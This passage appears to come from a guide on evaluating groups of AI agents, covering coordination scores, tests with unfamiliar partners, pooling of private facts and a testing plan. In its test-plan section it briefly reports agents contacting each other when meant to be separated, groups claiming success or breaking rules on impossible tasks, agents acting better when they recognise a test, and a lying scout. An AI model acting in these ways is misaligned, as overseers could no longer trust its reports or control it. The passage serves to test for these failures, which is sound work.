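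If all ten make the same guess, their sum is a multiple of ten, so they cannot hit a target of 203. They succeed if seven choose 20 and three choose 21, but nobody tells them who should choose which.

Riedl's test uses mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, which measures how many bits knowing *X* reveals about *Y*. If $V_t$ is the group's error in round *t* and $X_{k,t}$ is agent *k*'s guess relative to an equal share of the target, one of the scores is

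$$I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

A positive score means that the group's current state gives more information about its next state than the agents do separately, added together. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, but a match is always followed by another match, and a mismatch by another mismatch. Whether they match now gives one bit of information about the next round, while either choice alone gives none, so the score is 1. If the agents are exact copies and keep repeating one choice, each agent's choice gives the full bit, so the score is 1 − 2 = −1.

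Chance can also produce a positive score in short games. Riedl therefore recalculated the scores after shuffling the data in two ways. Swapping guesses between agents within a round removes any lasting differences between them. Shifting each agent's guesses in time keeps its habits but breaks its connection with the others.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules and a basic strategy, the second also gave each agent a personality, and the third added an instruction to consider what the others might guess.

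| Prompt | Groups with significant synergy between pairs | Do three agents' guesses help to predict the group's next error? | Lasting differences between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% | No | Fewest |
| Personality | 44% | No | More |
| Personality and thinking about others | 18% | Yes | Most |

Synergy here is the information about two agents' next guesses that comes only from looking at both agents' guesses together. Riedl concludes that only the last prompt turned the agents into a group with complementary roles and a common direction. However, this prompt explicitly told them to complement the group, and the three prompts did not differ significantly in how often groups found the target. Coordination scores can help explain a result, but they cannot replace *G*.

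On the score in the formula, only about 3.5% of individual groups were significant at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce, so that finding depends on pooling all the groups. Synergy did not predict success by itself and helped only when agents also shared overlapping information about the goal.

### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together may do well only with each other. A carmaker, for instance, does not know whether its self-driving cars will make up a small minority of traffic or most of it. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents more than 80 tests for this problem. The agents can train in a game for any length of time. The test then places them in the same game with unfamiliar agents, which the researchers trained separately, and allows no further learning.

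In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority and have to cope with a few strangers. In visitor mode, they are the minority and may have to fit in with the strangers' conventions. In a third mode, all the agents are copies of one policy. In Cleanup, an agent that only picks apples can do well as a visitor among agents that clean the river, but a group of its copies earns nothing because nobody cleans the river and no apples grow.

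The score is the average return of the tested agents:

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

where $c_i$ is 1 for each of the *m* tested agents and 0 for strangers. It leaves out what happens to the strangers, so Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring their return separately to see whether the tested agents do well at their expense.

Policies trained to maximise the group's reward were often less robust than policies trained on individual reward when they met agents they had not trained with. This may be because agents trained on a shared reward never meet a partner that exploits them. The guilty agents in Cleanup similarly lost out to selfish ones.

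The method draws each tested agent at random from the trained population, which puts teams of fixed specialists at a disadvantage. For example, a team of one cleaner and four pickers could be tested as five pickers. This is a fair test for cars that will meet in any combination, but not for a team that always works together.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) applied the method to language-model agents in a 2024 contest. Entrants wrote code to guide a language model through social situations such as haggling and organising a strike, without knowing the final scenarios or partners. The agents negotiated with moderate success but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms. The results are too old to be much of a guide to today's models, but the test still works for new ones.

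### Facts that only one member knows

Groups may also fail to use what their members know. In an experiment by Anthropic, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, and each agent also knew facts that the others didn't.

For example, suppose that four agents all know the same three strengths of candidate A, and each knows a different strength of candidate B. Each agent knows three strengths of A and only one of B. Together they know four strengths of B, so B is the better choice if all strengths count equally.

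Groups running Mythos 5 chose the right option in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups running the other models did so in 17% to 36%, worse than tossing a coin, because the facts known to every agent misled them. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could make the decision, but the groups failed to pool the facts.

Designers cannot tell from the score whether agents kept their facts to themselves or mentioned them and then gave way to the majority, but they can find out by checking whether the decisive facts appear in the discussion. Making agents more trusting could raise the score but create another weakness. Anthropic also tested agents that relied on four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As that scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

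### A test plan

Designers can combine these measures with five changes to the group or its tasks.

| Test | Result that shows a mismatch with *G* | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the group's size | Adding agents lowers *G* or reverses the group's choice | How a group larger than any tested would behave |
| Replace members | *G* collapses when an equally skilled newcomer joins | How the group copes with other kinds of partner |
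| Separate the agents | Forbidden behaviour appears only when they can communicate | Which message or agent started it |
| Include impossible tasks | The group claims success or breaks a rule instead of reporting the problem | That a rare failure never happens |
| Compare with one agent at equal cost | The single agent achieves more, or as much with fewer violations | Whether a team is better for other tasks |

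Designers should test one agent, the planned number and several sizes in between, because the effects of group size may not be gradual. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that interaction can amplify a model's bias, create a new one or overturn a preference, and that these effects change nonlinearly with group size. In Riedl's game, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%, which compounds to a fall of roughly 63% between 3 and 15 agents. The size at which groups stop being able to coordinate also varies by model. ScienceAlert reports that large groups may split until the parts are small enough to agree, while more capable models can coordinate in groups of 1,000 or more. *G* can also fall without any fault in the agents' behaviour, for example when there are too many robots for the available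 work, so designers should compare the result at each size with the best possible for that size.

Removing a member tests its role, while replacing one tests whether the group depends on particular partners or whether members that are copies of one another make the same mistakes. Designers should first check that the newcomer performs as well alone as the member it replaces. If *G* then rises when the newcomer runs a different model, the original members probably shared blind spots. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of a three-agent system in which joint errors were 3.53 times as common as they would have been if the agents erred independently. At that ratio, two agents that are each wrong 20% of the time would both be wrong about 14% of the time, instead of 4%. In that study, 57.2% of errors occurred when the agents agreed, so agreement was poor evidence that an answer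 was right.

To separate the agents, designers should cut off messages and shared records but leave everything else the same, including the instructions, because Vaid found that changing the wording can also affect behaviour. They should also check that the separation works, since OpenAI's agents found one another when they were supposed to be working alone. They can do this by placing a unique, harmless phrase in one agent's files and searching for it in what the others write. Copies of an agent may behave alike without any contact, so similar behaviour doesn't prove that they communicated.

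The test plan should include impossible tasks, because agents on OpenAI's message board mostly discussed tasks that no model had ever solved. The agents need a permitted way to report that a task cannot be done, and the test should run without access to outside systems. Each run of the whole group counts as one observation, because the agents in a group influence one another. If 30 groups of ten agents all behave well, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10% per group. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. Agents that recognise the test may also behave better in it than they would in real work.

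For the final comparison, four agents with 50,000 tokens each have the same total token budget as one agent with 200,000, although the team may finish sooner. Designers should compare rule violations as well as *G*, because Shen and colleagues' teams did better on business goals but worse on ethics. Some tests cannot show whether a team is worthwhile. In Riedl's game, a single agent that controlled the sum could find any target in nine guesses by halving the range each time, so the game measures how well agents coordinate, not whether the job needs ten of them. Designers should also tune the single agent's instructions as carefully as the team's, or the comparison will favour the team.
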